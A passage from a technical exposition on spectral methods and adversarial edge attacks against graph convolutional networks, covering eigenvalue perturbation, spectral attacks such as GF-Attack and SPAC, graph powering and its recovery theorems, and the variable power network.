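Jin and colleagues illustrate the problem with a graph of 4,000 nodes that average 2.1 neighbours inside their community and 0.1 outside, which gives a community eigenvalue of 2. The degrees roughly follow a Poisson distribution with mean 2.2, so the largest is about 9, which gives an eigenvalue of about 3. About 100 nodes have six or more neighbours, and each of them that lies well away from the other hubs adds an eigenvalue of at least 2.4. The community vector therefore ranks below a series of hub vectors instead of second. The hub vectors are useless for finding communities,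 because the vector of a star has half of its squared length on the hub and the other half on the hub's immediate neighbours.

The published settings are ambiguous. Jin and colleagues describe 2.1 and 0.1 as average degrees, but their reported signal-to-noise ratio of 0.91 (the second expected eigenvalue squared, divided by the first) fits only if the two numbers are a and b in the model. That would halve the number of neighbours. The largest eigenvalue, which comes from the hubs, would then exceed the community eigenvalue by a wider margin, at about 2.5 against 1.

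Hubs do this only in sparse graphs. If the 4,000 nodes each had 45 neighbours inside their community and five outside, the community eigenvalue would be 40, while the largest degree would be a little under 80, giving a hub eigenvalue of about 9. Making a sparse graph larger does not help, because the largest degree grows slowly while the community eigenvalue stays the same. With four million nodes and an average of 2.2 neighbours, the largest degree would be about 13.

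Deleting the nodes with the most edges is an obvious remedy, but according to Jin and colleagues, no pruning rule has been shown to work for the weakest communities that are recoverable in theory. Such a rule would have to prune enough to remove every hub, but not so much that it destroys the graph.

### Tails, and why matrix powers do not help

A GCN uses a normalised matrix, which removes the hubs' advantage, since no eigenvalue can exceed 1 whatever the degrees. But normalisation favours a different local oddity. Take any group of nodes S, and let its volume be the sum of its nodes' degrees. Give each node in S the square root of its degree and every other node zero. For the normalised adjacency matrix, the ratio xᵀMx / xᵀx then equals

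1 − (number of edges leaving S) / (volume of S)

A group of nodes connected to the rest of the graph by a single edge, which Jin and colleagues call a tail, scores close to 1. A tail of seven nodes, with six edges among them and one edge to the outside, has a volume of 13 and scores 12/13, or 0.92. It ranks above the community vector, which divides the whole 4,000-node graph into two halves and scores (2.1 − 0.1)/2.2, or 0.91. The self-loops in Â raise the two scores to 0.95 and 0.94, so the tail still ranks higher.

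Disconnected fragments are even worse, because each has an eigenvalue of exactly 1. A random graph with these averages contains about 50 pairs of nodes linked only to each other. Researchers often keep only the largest connected component, which removes the fragments but not the tails.

In the illustration by Jin and colleagues, the leading eigenvectors of A were concentrated on high-degree nodes, and those of the normalised Laplacian on tails. Clustering by these eigenvectors put 51% of nodes in the right community, about the same as chance.

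Raising the matrix to a power does not help either. If Au = λu, then A²u = λ²u, so a power of A has the same eigenvectors as A. Only the eigenvalues change, and the larger hub eigenvalues grow relative to the community ones. For example, a hub eigenvalue of 3 and a community eigenvalue of 2 become 81 and 16 in A⁴, which raises their ratio from 1.5 to about 5. A star also has the eigenvalue −√d, which an even power makes positive, so each hub then takes two places near the top of the spectrum. Normalising again after taking the power does change the eigenvectors, but in the same illustration the new ones also picked out tails. Mafi and colleagues use the shared eigenvectors in their feature attack. Because all powers of Â have the same eigenvectors, the best way to spread the attack over the nodes is the same for a linearised GCN of any depth.

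It is less clear how much hubs and tails matter to a GCN. Spectral clustering keeps only one or two eigenvectors, so its result depends on which ones come first, whereas a GCN keeps them all. In the 4,000-node example, two linear layers multiply the tail component by 0.95² = 0.90 and the community component by 0.94² = 0.88, so both pass almost unchanged and the tail does not crowd out the communities. On citation graphs, the GCN also uses node features. The objection about hubs and tails is therefore strong for clustering from edges alone and much weaker for a two-layer GCN with informative features.

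### What one edited edge does to an eigenvalue

Suppose an attacker changes A to A + E, where E is small. An eigenvector u of length 1 then becomes u + v, and its eigenvalue λ becomes λ + δ:

(A + E)(u + v) = (λ + δ)(u + v)

Subtracting Au = λu and dropping the products of two small terms leaves Av + Eu ≈ λv + δu. Now multiply from the left by uᵀ. Since A is symmetric, uᵀAv equals λuᵀv, and these terms cancel. What remains is

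δ ≈ uᵀEu

Adding an edge between i and j puts two ones into E, so the eigenvalue changes by about 2uᵢuⱼ. Deleting the edge changes it by about −2uᵢuⱼ.

In an example graph, 100 nodes form two equal communities, and each node has nine neighbours in its own community and one in the other. The squares of an eigenvector's entries add up to 1, so the entries of the second eigenvector are ±0.1. Adding an edge between the communities lowers its eigenvalue, which starts at 8, by about 0.02. An attacker who may change 5% of the 500 edges can therefore lower it by only about 0.5.

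The formula can also fail, because changing one edge is not always a small change. If an attacker joins a hub with nine neighbours to an isolated node, the hub's eigenvalue rises from 3 to √10, or about 3.16, but the formula predicts no change because the isolated node's entry in the eigenvector is zero.

For the normalised matrix, it is easier to work with the equation Au = λDu, which has the same eigenvalues. An edited edge simply adds a term to A and another to D, and the same steps give, for an added edge,

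δ ≈ (2uᵢuⱼ − λ(uᵢ² + uⱼ²)) / uᵀDu

The second part of the numerator reflects the higher degrees of the two nodes. A deletion has the opposite sign. The formula also holds for Â if the degrees include the self-loops. For the plain Laplacian D − A, an added edge raises an eigenvalue by (uᵢ − uⱼ)². (The paper that derives these formulas for attacks prints a minus sign here, but its own proof gives a plus.)

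In the 100-node example, the second eigenvalue of the normalised matrix is 0.8, and single edits change the two matrices as follows:

| Edit | Adjacency matrix (starts at 8) | Normalised matrix (starts at 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Add an edge between communities | −0.02 | −0.0036 |
| Delete an edge within a community | −0.02 | −0.0004 |
| Add an edge within a community | +0.02 | +0.0004 |
| Delete an edge between communities | +0.02 | +0.0036 |

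Adding a false edge and deleting a real one do equal damage to the adjacency matrix, but the addition does nine times as much damage as the deletion to the normalised matrix. This fits Metattack's tendency to add edges between classes.

A drop in the community eigenvalue cannot fully explain the harm an attack does, because the edges that DICE adds should lower the eigenvalue just as well, yet they do little harm. The shift in this eigenvalue is evidently a poor measure of how many predictions an attack will change.

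The eigenvectors move too. To first order, u picks up a share of every other eigenvector w equal to

wᵀEu / (λ − μ)

where μ is the eigenvalue of w. Here the two complaints about the Laplacian meet. Suppose that wᵀEu is 0.05. If μ is 2 away from λ, the edit mixes 2.5% of w into u. If a hub or tail has put an eigenvalue only 0.1 away, the share is 50%. The Davis–Kahan theorem makes the idea rigorous by bounding the rotation of an eigenvector in terms of the size of the edit divided by the gap. A graph with good spectral separation is therefore easier to cluster, and its leading eigenvectors are also harder to disturb.

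### Attacks that aim at the spectrum

Scoring every candidate edge with the formulas takes little computation, and several attacks use them instead of the network's loss. These attacks can work without labels or access to the trained model.

Bojchevski and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning*, attack DeepWalk, a method that uses random walks to give each node an embedding, a short list of numbers that summarises its position in the graph. This is a poisoning attack, so in principle the attacker would have to rerun the walks and retrain for every candidate edge. They avoid this in three steps:

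- Under certain assumptions, DeepWalk is equivalent to approximating a matrix built from powers of D⁻¹A by one of low rank K. The error of the best approximation depends only on the singular values after the first K, so the attacker can compute the loss without any training.
- Leaving out a logarithm that DeepWalk applies to each entry, the singular values have an upper bound that depends only on the smallest degree and the eigenvalues λ of Au = λDu. For walks with a window of T steps, the bound is |λ + λ² + … + λᵀ| divided by the smallest degree (the last exponent is T).
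- The formula for an edited edge gives the new eigenvalues in constant time, and from them an estimate of the new loss. The attacker scores each candidate this way and makes the edits with the highest scores.

On 20,000 random candidate edits to Cora, the estimate had a correlation of 0.90 with the true loss, compared with 0.11 for an estimate designed for use with gradients.

The attack, A_DW3, considers every edge for deletion except one per node, which it keeps so that no node becomes isolated. There are too many possible additions to score them all, so Bojchevski and Günnemann sample 20,000 node pairs. They found that another method, A_abr ("add by remove"), worked better for additions. It adds several times as many random edges as the budget allows, then deletes added edges until only the permitted number remains. Jin and colleagues use A_DW3 for deletions and A_abr for additions when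 testing graph powering.

The attack is strong against embeddings. On a graph of political blogs, adding 6% more edges reduced classification performance by more than 23%, although deleting edges had little effect on that graph. The attack still did some damage when the attacker was barred from half of the nodes. The chosen edges did not stand out from other edges in their centrality or the degrees of their endpoints.

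The evidence is weaker for GCNs. When Bojchevski and Günnemann trained a GCN on Cora after deleting 3.1% of the edges with A_DW3, its F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) fell by 3.3%. Deleting twice as many edges lowered it by only 2.3%, while a simple baseline that deletes central edges lowered it by 6.3% at the original 3.1% budget. These results look noisy. On Citeseer, A_DW3 clearly beat the baseline.

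A_abr looks weak as an evasion attack. Jin and colleagues report that changing 10% of Citeseer's edges with A_abr lowered a plain GCN's accuracy from 70.3% to 67.8%, while DICE lowered it to 66.3% with the same budget. Withstanding A_abr is therefore an easier test than withstanding DICE, at least on this graph.

GF-Attack takes aim at a GCN's filter directly. Chang, Rong and colleagues (2019), in *A Restricted Black-box Adversarial Framework Towards Attacking Graph Embedding Models*, assume an attacker who sees the graph and the features but no labels, predictions or weights. They start from the operator I + D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2), which almost removes the highest frequencies. The attack looks for edits that raise the 128 smallest eigenvalues, so that more of the jagged part of the features gets through. For a network with K layers, the score of an edit is

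(sum of (λ′ + 1)^(2K) over these eigenvalues) × (strength of the features along their eigenvectors)

where λ′ is the eigenvalue of the normalised adjacency matrix after the edit. The published algorithm updates only the eigenvalues for each candidate. The second factor is then the same for every edit, so the features have no influence on which edges the attacker picks.

With one changed edge per target, GF-Attack lowered the accuracy of a GCN by 7.6 points on Cora, 7.8 on Citeseer and 8.0 on Pubmed, while random edits lowered it by 1.9, 2.9 and 1.8 points. This is a respectable result for an attacker with no labels. One-edge evasion attacks were much more effective in the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, but the targets there were chosen differently. *Adversarial Attack Framework on Graph Embedding Models with Limited Knowledge* (2021) extends GF-Attack to five types of model and no longer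 requires assuming a number of layers.

SPAC ("spectral attack") is designed to shift the whole spectrum. *Graph Structural Attack by Perturbing Spectral Distance* (Lin, Blaser and Wang, 2021) defines the distance between two graphs as the Euclidean distance between their lists of normalised Laplacian eigenvalues in increasing order. The attacker maximises this distance within the budget using fractional edges, much as in the projected gradient attack. Computing all the eigenvalues takes time cubic in the number of nodes, so Lin and colleagues track only the largest and smallest ones and update them with perturbation formulas, which makes the running time quadratic.

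Lin and colleagues report that the attack works for evasion and poisoning, with and without access to the model. But eigenvalues alone do not fully measure the damage. Suppose an attacker swaps all the neighbours of two papers from different fields. Both papers now have entirely the wrong neighbours, but the graph has the same shape as before, so its eigenvalues are unchanged and the spectral distance is zero.

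Defenders can use the same mathematics. *Spectral Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Network* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2022) trains a network against small changes to the leading eigenvalues and eigenvectors. These changes are continuous, so they are easier to search than sets of edges.

### Which frequencies attacks disturb

Studies disagree about which part of the spectrum a defence should keep. GCN-SVD, the defence inspired by Nettack's edits, keeps only the leading components of the adjacency matrix. Khan, Ben Hamza and Youssef (2025), in *Fixed-Point Graph Convolutional Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, likewise keep low frequencies and damp high ones. They describe a rival, Mid-GCN, which passes the middle frequencies, based on the observation that attacks affect the middle eigenvalues of the Laplacian least. They object that these frequencies may not hold enough of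 the graph's structure.

Lin and colleagues think both ends of the spectrum play a role. When they rebuilt a small social network from its lowest frequencies alone, the links within clusters came out strongly, while the highest frequencies brought out the links between clusters. An attacker who wants to blur the clusters therefore has reason to disturb both ends.

Part of the disagreement comes from different uses of "high frequency". GCN-SVD ranks components by singular value, which for a symmetric matrix is the absolute value of the eigenvalue, so it discards the components with adjacency eigenvalues near zero. If all nodes have the same degree, these correspond to normalised Laplacian eigenvalues near 1, in the middle of the range from 0 to 2. The "high frequencies" that GCN-SVD removes are therefore roughly the middle frequencies that Mid-GCN keeps.

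This sharpens the conflict, because one defence discards what the other relies on. Both observations could still be correct. The one behind Mid-GCN concerns eigenvalues. These are closely spaced in the middle of the spectrum, and where the gaps between them are tiny, a small edit can thoroughly mix the eigenvectors while barely changing their eigenvalues. A filter that passes these frequencies would then apply nearly the same multipliers as before to quite different components.

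No attack can change only one part of the spectrum. The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal, which for A stays at zero when edges are added or removed. If false edges lower the eigenvalues of the smooth eigenvectors, others must rise by the same total. A study's findings will depend on whether it measures shifts in eigenvalues, rotations of eigenvectors or the features that pass through the filter. Only a test that links one of these to wrong predictions could show which frequencies a defence should protect. A defence's success against one attack is indirect evidence at best.

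### When small edits change little

Some results also favour the existing operators. For smooth filters, whose response varies gradually with the eigenvalue, Kenlay and colleagues (2021) and Gama and colleagues proved stability bounds, which limit how much a filter's output can change when the graph changes. Lin and colleagues, summarising this literature, note that filters become unstable if the edited edges join low-degree nodes or cluster around a single node.

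A simple bound for one GCN layer shows why. When Â becomes Â′, the output for a signal x changes in length by at most ‖Â′ − Â‖ times the length of x. The norm ‖·‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. For a symmetric matrix, it is no greater than the largest row sum, counting every entry as positive. An added edge changes three things in a node's row: the new neighbour gets an entry, and the entries for the node itself and its old neighbours shrink. If all nodes start with the same degree, the bound is:

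| Edit | Largest possible change, relative to the signal |
|---|---|
| One edge between two nodes with 19 neighbours each | 0.07 |
| One edge between two nodes with one neighbour each | 0.59 |
| Ten edges from one node with 19 neighbours to ten others | 0.59 |

Only the worst row counts, so the effects of edits that are far apart do not add up. A hundred new edges, each joining two well-connected nodes in a different part of the graph, still give 0.07.

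For two layers without the ReLU, the bound doubles. For nodes with one neighbour it becomes 1.18, which is uninformative because the change in Â² can never exceed 1. Citation graphs are so sparse that they come close to this case.

The bound also applies to the error over the whole graph, so it does not protect individual nodes. If a signal has the same magnitude at each of Cora's 2,708 nodes, its Euclidean norm is about 52 times its magnitude at one node, and an error of 7% of the norm is almost four times that magnitude. This error would be harmless if spread over the graph, but it could easily flip a target node's label if concentrated there. The calculation assumes that the weights stay fixed, so it does not cover poisoning either.

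Stability bounds are therefore informative about average accuracy under evasion when nodes have many neighbours and the edits are scattered. They also help in judging defences that cut off part of the spectrum. The response of Â, 1 − λ, is smooth, so a small shift in an eigenvalue has a small effect. A filter that keeps only the ten lowest frequencies changes abruptly at the cut-off, so if an edit makes the tenth and eleventh eigenvalues trade places, another component replaces one in the output. Unlike a plain GCN layer, such a filter needs a wide gap between these two eigenvalues.

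## Replacing the Laplacian: graph powering and what is proved about it

A power of the adjacency matrix has the same eigenvectors as the matrix itself, so taking a power cannot remove the effect of hubs. In *Graph powering and spectral robustness*, Abbe, Boix and colleagues (2018) take a power of the graph instead. The powered graph of order r has the same nodes and joins every two that are within distance r of each other. Its adjacency matrix, with self-loops, is (I + A)^r with every nonzero entry replaced by 1.

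A star with four leaves shows how A² differs from the powered graph of order 2. The entries of A² count two-step walks. Four such walks lead from the hub back to itself, and one leads from each leaf to every leaf, including itself, so the hub's diagonal entry is 4 and all other nonzero entries are 1. The powered graph joins every pair of nodes, so all five nodes have degree 4 and the leading eigenvector gives them equal values.

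The eigenvectors change because the entries are replaced with 1. This replacement also limits how much any pair of nodes can contribute, however many walks connect them. The order must not be too large, because at the diameter of a connected graph every node is joined to every other and the graph's original structure is lost. Abbe and colleagues suggest the square root of the diameter as a rule of thumb.

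The graph of 4,000 nodes with, on average, 2.1 neighbours inside the community and 0.1 outside illustrates the effect. Roughly 30 nodes lie within two steps of a hub with nine neighbours, so they are all within four steps of one another. Powering the graph to order 4 joins every two of these nodes, which makes them a clique, and a clique of m nodes has the eigenvalue m − 1. The hub's eigenvalue therefore grows, but the communities' eigenvalue grows faster. The figure of 71 below comes from a heuristic formula by Abbe and colleagues, and the tail is a path of seven nodes.

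| | Original graph | Powered graph, order 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Adjacency matrix: hub | 3 | at least 29 |
| Adjacency matrix: communities | 2 | about 71 |
| Normalised matrix: tail | 0.92 | 0.54 |
| Normalised matrix: communities | 0.91 | 0.73 |

In both matrices, the communities move from below the local oddity to above it. The drawback is a denser graph, in which the average node has about 41 neighbours instead of 2.2.

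Powering also brings in evidence from beyond a node's direct neighbours. Abbe and colleagues give an example with a = 3 and b = 2, in which a node v has three neighbours. Two of them each have two neighbours known to be in community 1, and the third has many neighbours known to be in community 2. The most likely labelling of the whole group puts v in community 1, because it puts two of v's three neighbours there. But those two are each only about 69% likely to be in community 1, while the third is almost certainly in community 2. Considered on its own, v is therefore slightly more likely (about 52%) to be in community 2. Powering connects v directly to the third neighbour's many neighbours, so they count too.

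### Counting walks, and the recovery threshold

Graph powering grew out of operators that count walks. A hub produces a large eigenvalue because walks can go back and forth between it and its neighbours. The non-backtracking matrix rules out these immediate reversals. It has a row and a column for each direction of each edge, with a 1 where one directed edge continues another without reversing it. On a star, a non-backtracking walk can go at most from one leaf through the hub to another leaf, so all the matrix's eigenvalues are zero.

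Massoulié (2013), in *Community detection thresholds and the weak Ramanujan property*, used a stricter rule. The matrix Pₖ counts the self-avoiding paths of k edges between two nodes, which visit no node twice. With it, Massoulié proved that communities in a sparse stochastic block model are recoverable whenever

ξ₂² > ξ₁, where ξ₁ = (a + b)/2 and ξ₂ = (a − b)/2

Here ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the average degree and the community eigenvalue of the expected adjacency matrix. The Kesten–Stigum threshold is where the signal-to-noise ratio ξ₂²/ξ₁ equals 1. Decelle and colleagues conjectured in 2011 that recovery is possible above this threshold. Mossel, Neeman and Sly gave their own proof of this and also proved that no method can beat guessing below the threshold.

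Recovery here means weak recovery, which is labelling nodes better than chance by a margin that does not vanish as the graph grows. Near-perfect recovery is impossible in such sparse graphs because some nodes have no edges (about 11% when the average degree is 2.2).

Counting nodes explains the threshold. If ξ₁ = 2.2 and ξ₂ = 2.0, a typical node has about 2.2⁴ = 23 nodes exactly four steps away, and on average 2.0⁴ = 16 more of them are in its own community than in the other. If coin tosses decided the communities of these 23 nodes, the difference would typically be around √23 = 4.8, so the signal of 16 is well above the noise. In general, the signal at distance r, ξ₂^r, has to exceed the noise, ξ₁^(r/2), which means that ξ₂² must exceed ξ₁. With ξ₂ = 1.4, the signal at four steps would be only 3.8, and it would fall further below the noise at larger distances.

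Node features make weak recovery possible with a weaker edge signal. *Contextual Stochastic Block Model* (2020) shows that, in a block model with features, weak recovery is possible once the signal-to-noise ratios of the edges and the features sum to more than 1. A GCN on a citation graph could therefore benefit from edges that would be useless by themselves.

Counting walks works poorly on graphs with cliques. In a clique of five nodes, each directed edge has three continuations, so the non-backtracking matrix has an eigenvalue of about 3, which would rank above a community eigenvalue of 2. Counting only self-avoiding paths doesn't remove the problem, since 336 such paths of length four connect each pair of nodes in a clique of ten, whereas the powered graph has a single edge between them. Path counts are still useful on random graphs with few cliques, as in *Phase Transition for Stochastic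 Block Model with more than √n Communities* (2025).

### What Abbe and colleagues prove, and what they conjecture

Their main theorem concerns two equal communities above the threshold, with r growing like a small multiple of log n. With high probability, the powered graph's largest eigenvalue is of order ξ₁^r, the next is of order ξ₂^r, and all others are at most ξ₁^(r/2) times a power of log n. The second eigenvector gives weak recovery down to the threshold. They also prove the same result, which Massoulié had conjectured, for the matrix that joins only nodes at distance exactly r.

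They also consider random graphs without communities, where the second eigenvalue should be small. In the original graph, the two largest eigenvalues are of the same order because both come from hubs. After powering, the largest is of order d^r, where d is the average degree, and the second is at most d^(r/2) times a power of log n. This bound can't be improved much. Even for a random graph in which every node has exactly d neighbours, the second eigenvalue after powering is at least about (r + 1)d^(r/2) when d is large. In the head count above, using this value would make the noise about 24 instead of 4.8, so the constants omitted from such comparisons are not small.

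The claim that graph powering copes with cliques rests on simulations and conjectures. Abbe and colleagues test it on a geometric model, which scatters nodes in the plane around two centres and joins those close together, producing many "tangles" (dense patches of overlapping cliques). They also test it on a mix of this model and a stochastic block model. On mixed graphs of 4,000 nodes, graph powering put 66.6% of nodes in the right community, compared with 63.0% for the normalised Laplacian and 50.8% for both the adjacency and non-backtracking matrices. The lead over the normalised Laplacian is modest but may grow with graph size. On pure block-model graphs near the threshold, the normalised Laplacian did fairly well with 4,000 nodes but fell below 51% with 100,000.

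These simulations used orders between 0.3 and 0.5 times the diameter. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that much smaller orders fall short of the best possible accuracy on the geometric model when the two centres are far apart, because each leading eigenvector concentrates on one dense region. They recommend pruning and normalising the graph so that a smaller order can work, but they have not proved that this succeeds.

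"Robustness" in their title refers to naturally occurring irregularities. They considered an adversary who can edit a limited number of edges, but chose the geometric model instead. Their reason was that guarantees against worst-case edits usually cover far fewer cliques than real graphs contain.

### The variable power operator

Jin and colleagues generalise the powered graph by giving each distance its own weight. Let A^[k] be the matrix with a 1 for every pair of nodes whose shortest distance is exactly k, so that A^[0] is the identity and A^[1] is A. The variable power operator of order r is

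θ₀A^[0] + θ₁A^[1] + … + θᵣA^[r]

With r = 1 and both weights equal to 1, the variable power operator is A + I, the matrix that Kipf and Welling normalise. With all weights equal to 1, it is the adjacency matrix of the powered graph of order r with self-loops. The weights are parameters of the network and may be negative. A polynomial filter of degree r also reaches r steps out, but it has the eigenvectors of the matrix it starts from. The matrices A^[k] are generally not polynomials in A, so the eigenvectors of the variable power operator generally differ from those of A.

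Their Theorem 3 extends the result of Abbe and colleagues to this operator. It assumes that

- the graph comes from a stochastic block model with two equal communities,
- ξ₂²/ξ₁ > 1,
- r is about c log n, with c log ξ₁ < 1/4, and
- the weights θₖ do not vanish for k > r/2.

Write ‖θ‖₁ for the sum of the weights' absolute values. The theorem then puts the largest eigenvalue at the order of ‖θ‖₁ξ₁^r and the second at ‖θ‖₁ξ₂^r. All others are at most ‖θ‖₁ξ₁^(r/2), up to a factor of log n and an arbitrarily small power of n. The two leading eigenvectors suffice to recover the communities as n goes to infinity. (The 2019 preprint misprints the second eigenvalue as ‖θ‖₁ξ₁^r, the same as the first. The version published in 2021 has it right.)

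The proof, which Jin and colleagues give in the preprint's appendix, compares the operator with path counts:

1. **Path counts.** For each k from r/2 to r, Massoulié's matrix Pₖ has eigenvalues of about ξ₁^k and ξ₂^k, and the two matching eigenvectors are nearly the same for every such k. Vectors at right angles to both grow by little more than a factor of ξ₁^(r/2). The weighted sum of these matrices therefore has the same two leading eigenvectors.
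2. **From paths to distances.** In a tree, exactly one path connects any two nodes, so A^[k] equals Pₖ. The condition on r keeps the graph close to a tree: with high probability, no node has more than one cycle within r steps. The two matrices then differ by at most 1 in any entry, and only for pairs of nodes near the same cycle. The norm of the difference is at most ξ₁^(r/2), up to logarithms and the weights.
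3. **Short distances.** The terms with k < r/2 are still missing. Together they have at most about ξ₁^(r/2) nonzero entries per row, again up to logarithms, which limits their norm in the same way.
4. **Putting them together.** The operator is thus the sum from step 1 plus a remainder of order ξ₁^(r/2). By Weyl's inequality, no eigenvalue moves by more than the norm of the remainder. Since ξ₂² > ξ₁, this is small compared with ξ₂^r. The gaps around the two leading eigenvalues are also much larger than the remainder, so by the Davis–Kahan theorem their eigenvectors barely rotate.

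What this establishes is weak recovery, which is less than the theorem's wording suggests.

The proof also requires all the weights θₖ to have the same sign, although the theorem does not state this. One step replaces each θₖ with its absolute value, which fails if terms cancel. For example, let the weight at distance r − 1 be ξ₁, the weight at distance r be −1, and the rest be negligible. These two weights then contribute ξ₁ × ξ₁^(r−1) and −ξ₁^r to the leading eigenvalue, which sum to zero.

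The factor ‖θ‖₁ is also doubtful. When all weights equal 1, ‖θ‖₁ is r + 1, so the formula gives a largest eigenvalue of (r + 1)ξ₁^r, but Abbe and colleagues prove that this eigenvalue is of order ξ₁^r. Their result must be right, because the number of nodes within r steps is roughly 1 + ξ₁ + … + ξ₁^r, which for ξ₁ = 2.2 never exceeds 1.83 × ξ₁^r. The error does not undermine the separation for equal weights, but the formula overstates both leading eigenvalues when most of the weight is on short distances.

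### How far the theorem reaches

The condition on r can be rewritten as r < log n / (4 log ξ₁). It is a statement about graphs that grow without limit, so strictly speaking it neither allows nor forbids any order on a given graph. As a numerical guide, it allows an order of up to 2.6 for 4,000 nodes with an average degree of 2.2. Citation graphs get less:

| Graph | Average degree | Order the condition allows | Orders Jin and colleagues use |
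|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 2.8 | 1.9 | 3 and 4 |
| Cora | 4.0 | 1.4 | 3 and 4 |
| Pubmed | 4.5 | 1.6 | 2 and 3 |

The experiments exceed the limit on all three graphs. The limit matters because it keeps the neighbourhood of every node tree-like. Citation graphs are not tree-like even at short range, because papers on the same subject tend to cite one another and form triangles. Their degrees also vary more than a block model's, and at order 2 a paper with 100 neighbours forms a clique of 101 with them. The network also prunes and normalises the operator, which the theorem does not cover. The theorem is a reason to try powering on citation graphs, but the evidence that it works on them has to come from experiments.

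The block-model experiment may fall within the theorem, even though the signal-to-noise ratios that Jin and colleagues report, 0.58 to 0.91, are all below the threshold. Their settings are ambiguous, but the network's accuracy suggests how to read them. In the setting given as 2.1 and 0.1, the network reached 87% with only 0.5% of the nodes labelled and no informative features. If those numbers were the model's a and b, the average degree would be 1.1. More than 80% of the nodes would then lie outside the largest connected component, mostly in fragments without a single label, and accuracy could hardly exceed 60%. More likely, the two numbers are average degrees and the reported 0.91 is ξ₂/ξ₁ rather than ξ₂²/ξ₁. The true ratio in that setting would then be 1.82, above the threshold.

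The theorem does not model an attacker, but Jin and colleagues link it to robustness, arguing that it tolerates random connections between communities. This is correct for random edits. DICE, for instance, turns one block model into another with a smaller ξ₂. In the 4,000-node example, changing 10% of the edges this way lowers ξ₂ from 2.0 to 1.78 and the signal-to-noise ratio from 1.82 to 1.44. The attacker would have to change about 23% of the edges to reach the threshold.

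Suppose instead that the attacker targets the nine-neighbour hub, giving it 13 more edges to nodes picked at random. About 71 nodes then lie within two steps of the hub, and in the powered graph of order 4 they form a clique with an eigenvalue of 70, which is close to the rough estimate of 71 for the communities. The community eigenvector would still exist, and a GCN could still use it, but it would no longer stand out clearly in the way the theorem guarantees. In the original graph the hub already dominates without added edges, so powering does force the attacker to edit the graph, but the 13 edges needed are only 0.3% of its 4,400.

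### Recovering communities after adversarial edits

*How Robust are Reconstruction Thresholds for Community Detection?* (Moitra, Perry and Wein, 2015) studies block-model graphs edited by an adversary who knows the communities but may only add edges within them and delete edges between them. These changes seem helpful, but they can make it impossible to recover the communities. The adversary finds nodes with exactly two neighbours, both in the other community, and deletes their edges. Each deletion removes a misleading edge, but it also destroys a two-step path between two nodes of the same community, and methods that work close to the threshold need such paths.

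They prove that for every average degree above 1, there is a signal-to-noise ratio above 1 at which recovery is possible in the random graph but impossible for any method after these edits. Graph powering works down to the threshold in random graphs, so at this ratio it succeeds before the edits and fails after them. However, this adversary may make any number of helpful edits, unlike an attacker with a budget of 5%.

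Semidefinite programming, which replaces the search over all ways of splitting the graph with a convex optimisation problem over matrices, does better. Moitra and colleagues prove that it withstands any number of helpful edits if the signal-to-noise ratio exceeds some constant larger than 1 and a is more than 20, which means an average degree above 10, several times that of the citation graphs. For harmful edits, *Semidefinite Programs on Sparse Random Graphs and their Application to Community Detection* (2015) gives a test for whether a graph has communities at all. The test's detection threshold stays the same if the number of edges an adversary changes is a vanishing fraction of n, while the non-backtracking matrix appears fragile under such edits. Ding, d'Orsi, Nasser and Steurer later found an efficient algorithm that recovers communities down to the threshold even if an adversary edits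 a small constant fraction of the edges. Their algorithm also uses convex optimisation rather than the eigenvectors of a fixed operator.

The result closest to graph powering comes from Stephan and Massoulié (2018), in *Robustness of spectral methods for community detection*. They study a single distance matrix A^[ℓ], with any number of equally large communities, and let the adversary add and delete edges freely as long as the edits touch at most m nodes. Distances are more stable than path counts, because a new clique can create a huge number of paths between two nodes but can change their entry in A^[ℓ] only between 0 and 1. Weak recovery survives if m is small compared with

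(ξ₂²/ξ₁)^(ℓ/2) / log n

and they show that this is close to the best possible. (Their detailed theorem has ℓ in place of ℓ/2. But a clique planted on m nodes creates an eigenvalue of about m × ξ₁^(ℓ/2), which overtakes the community eigenvalue ξ₂^ℓ once m exceeds (ξ₂²/ξ₁)^(ℓ/2), so the stricter limit looks right.)

The limit grows as a small power of n, and more slowly the closer the graph is to the threshold. The proof also requires ℓ to be less than a twelfth of log n / log ξ₁. With ξ₁ = 2.2 and ξ₂ = 2.0, ℓ must be below 1 for 4,000 nodes. For a million nodes, ℓ must be below 1.5, and the limit is fewer than two touched nodes even before dividing by log n. By contrast, an attacker who changes 5% of Cora's edges can touch about 540 nodes, a fifth of the graph. Stephan and Massoulié prove that a distance-based operator can withstand a deliberate attack, but only on graphs far larger than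 any in these experiments. Their proof doesn't cover the weighted sum of distance matrices or a GCN that uses it.

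## Building a network on the powered operator

The variable power network (VPN) is a GCN whose layers multiply by a version of the variable power operator instead of Â. Jin and colleagues keep the rest of Kipf and Welling's design, including the two layers and 16 hidden features per node. However, they remove most of the operator's entries before the network uses it, so the matrix in the trained network differs from the one in their theorem.

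### The recipe

1. For each k up to r, compute the distance matrix A^[k] by subtracting the adjacency matrix of the powered graph of order k − 1 from that of order k. The order r is 3 for Cora and Citeseer and 2 for Pubmed.
2. For each node, rank all nodes within r steps by the Euclidean distance between their features and its own, and keep only the closest s·d. Here d is the node's degree in the original graph. The factor s is 1 for hubs (degrees more than two standard deviations above the average) and slightly more than 1 for other nodes.
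3. Multiply the surviving entries at each distance k by θₖ and add up the matrices.
4. Add the identity matrix and normalise with the original degrees.
5. Train the network with Adam, a form of gradient descent. The learning rate is 0.01 for the weight matrices and 0.00001 for θ. Training stops when validation accuracy has not improved for 40 steps.
6. Prune again, this time ranking nodes by the hidden features that the trained network computes for them. Then continue training from the current weights.

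With bars for the pruned matrices, the operator is

D^(−1/2) (I + θ₀Ā^[0] + θ₁Ā^[1] + … + θᵣĀ^[r]) D^(−1/2), where Dᵢᵢ = dᵢ + 1

In the 2019 preprint, Jin and colleagues used a simpler procedure. They let each node keep twice as many neighbours as it had originally, described only one round of pruning, and trained for exactly 200 steps.

The theory suggests an order of about log n, which is roughly 8 for Cora, but orders of 2 to 4 reportedly suffice in practice. Higher orders also make the graph dense. For example, if every node has four neighbours and there are no cycles nearby, each node has 52 others within three steps, and pruning keeps four or five of them.

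The description leaves open whether to keep a pair of nodes when node i ranks j among its closest candidates but j does not rank i among its own. Keeping such pairs can give a node that many others choose far more than s·d neighbours, while dropping them may leave some nodes with no neighbours.

### Distance weights that hardly move

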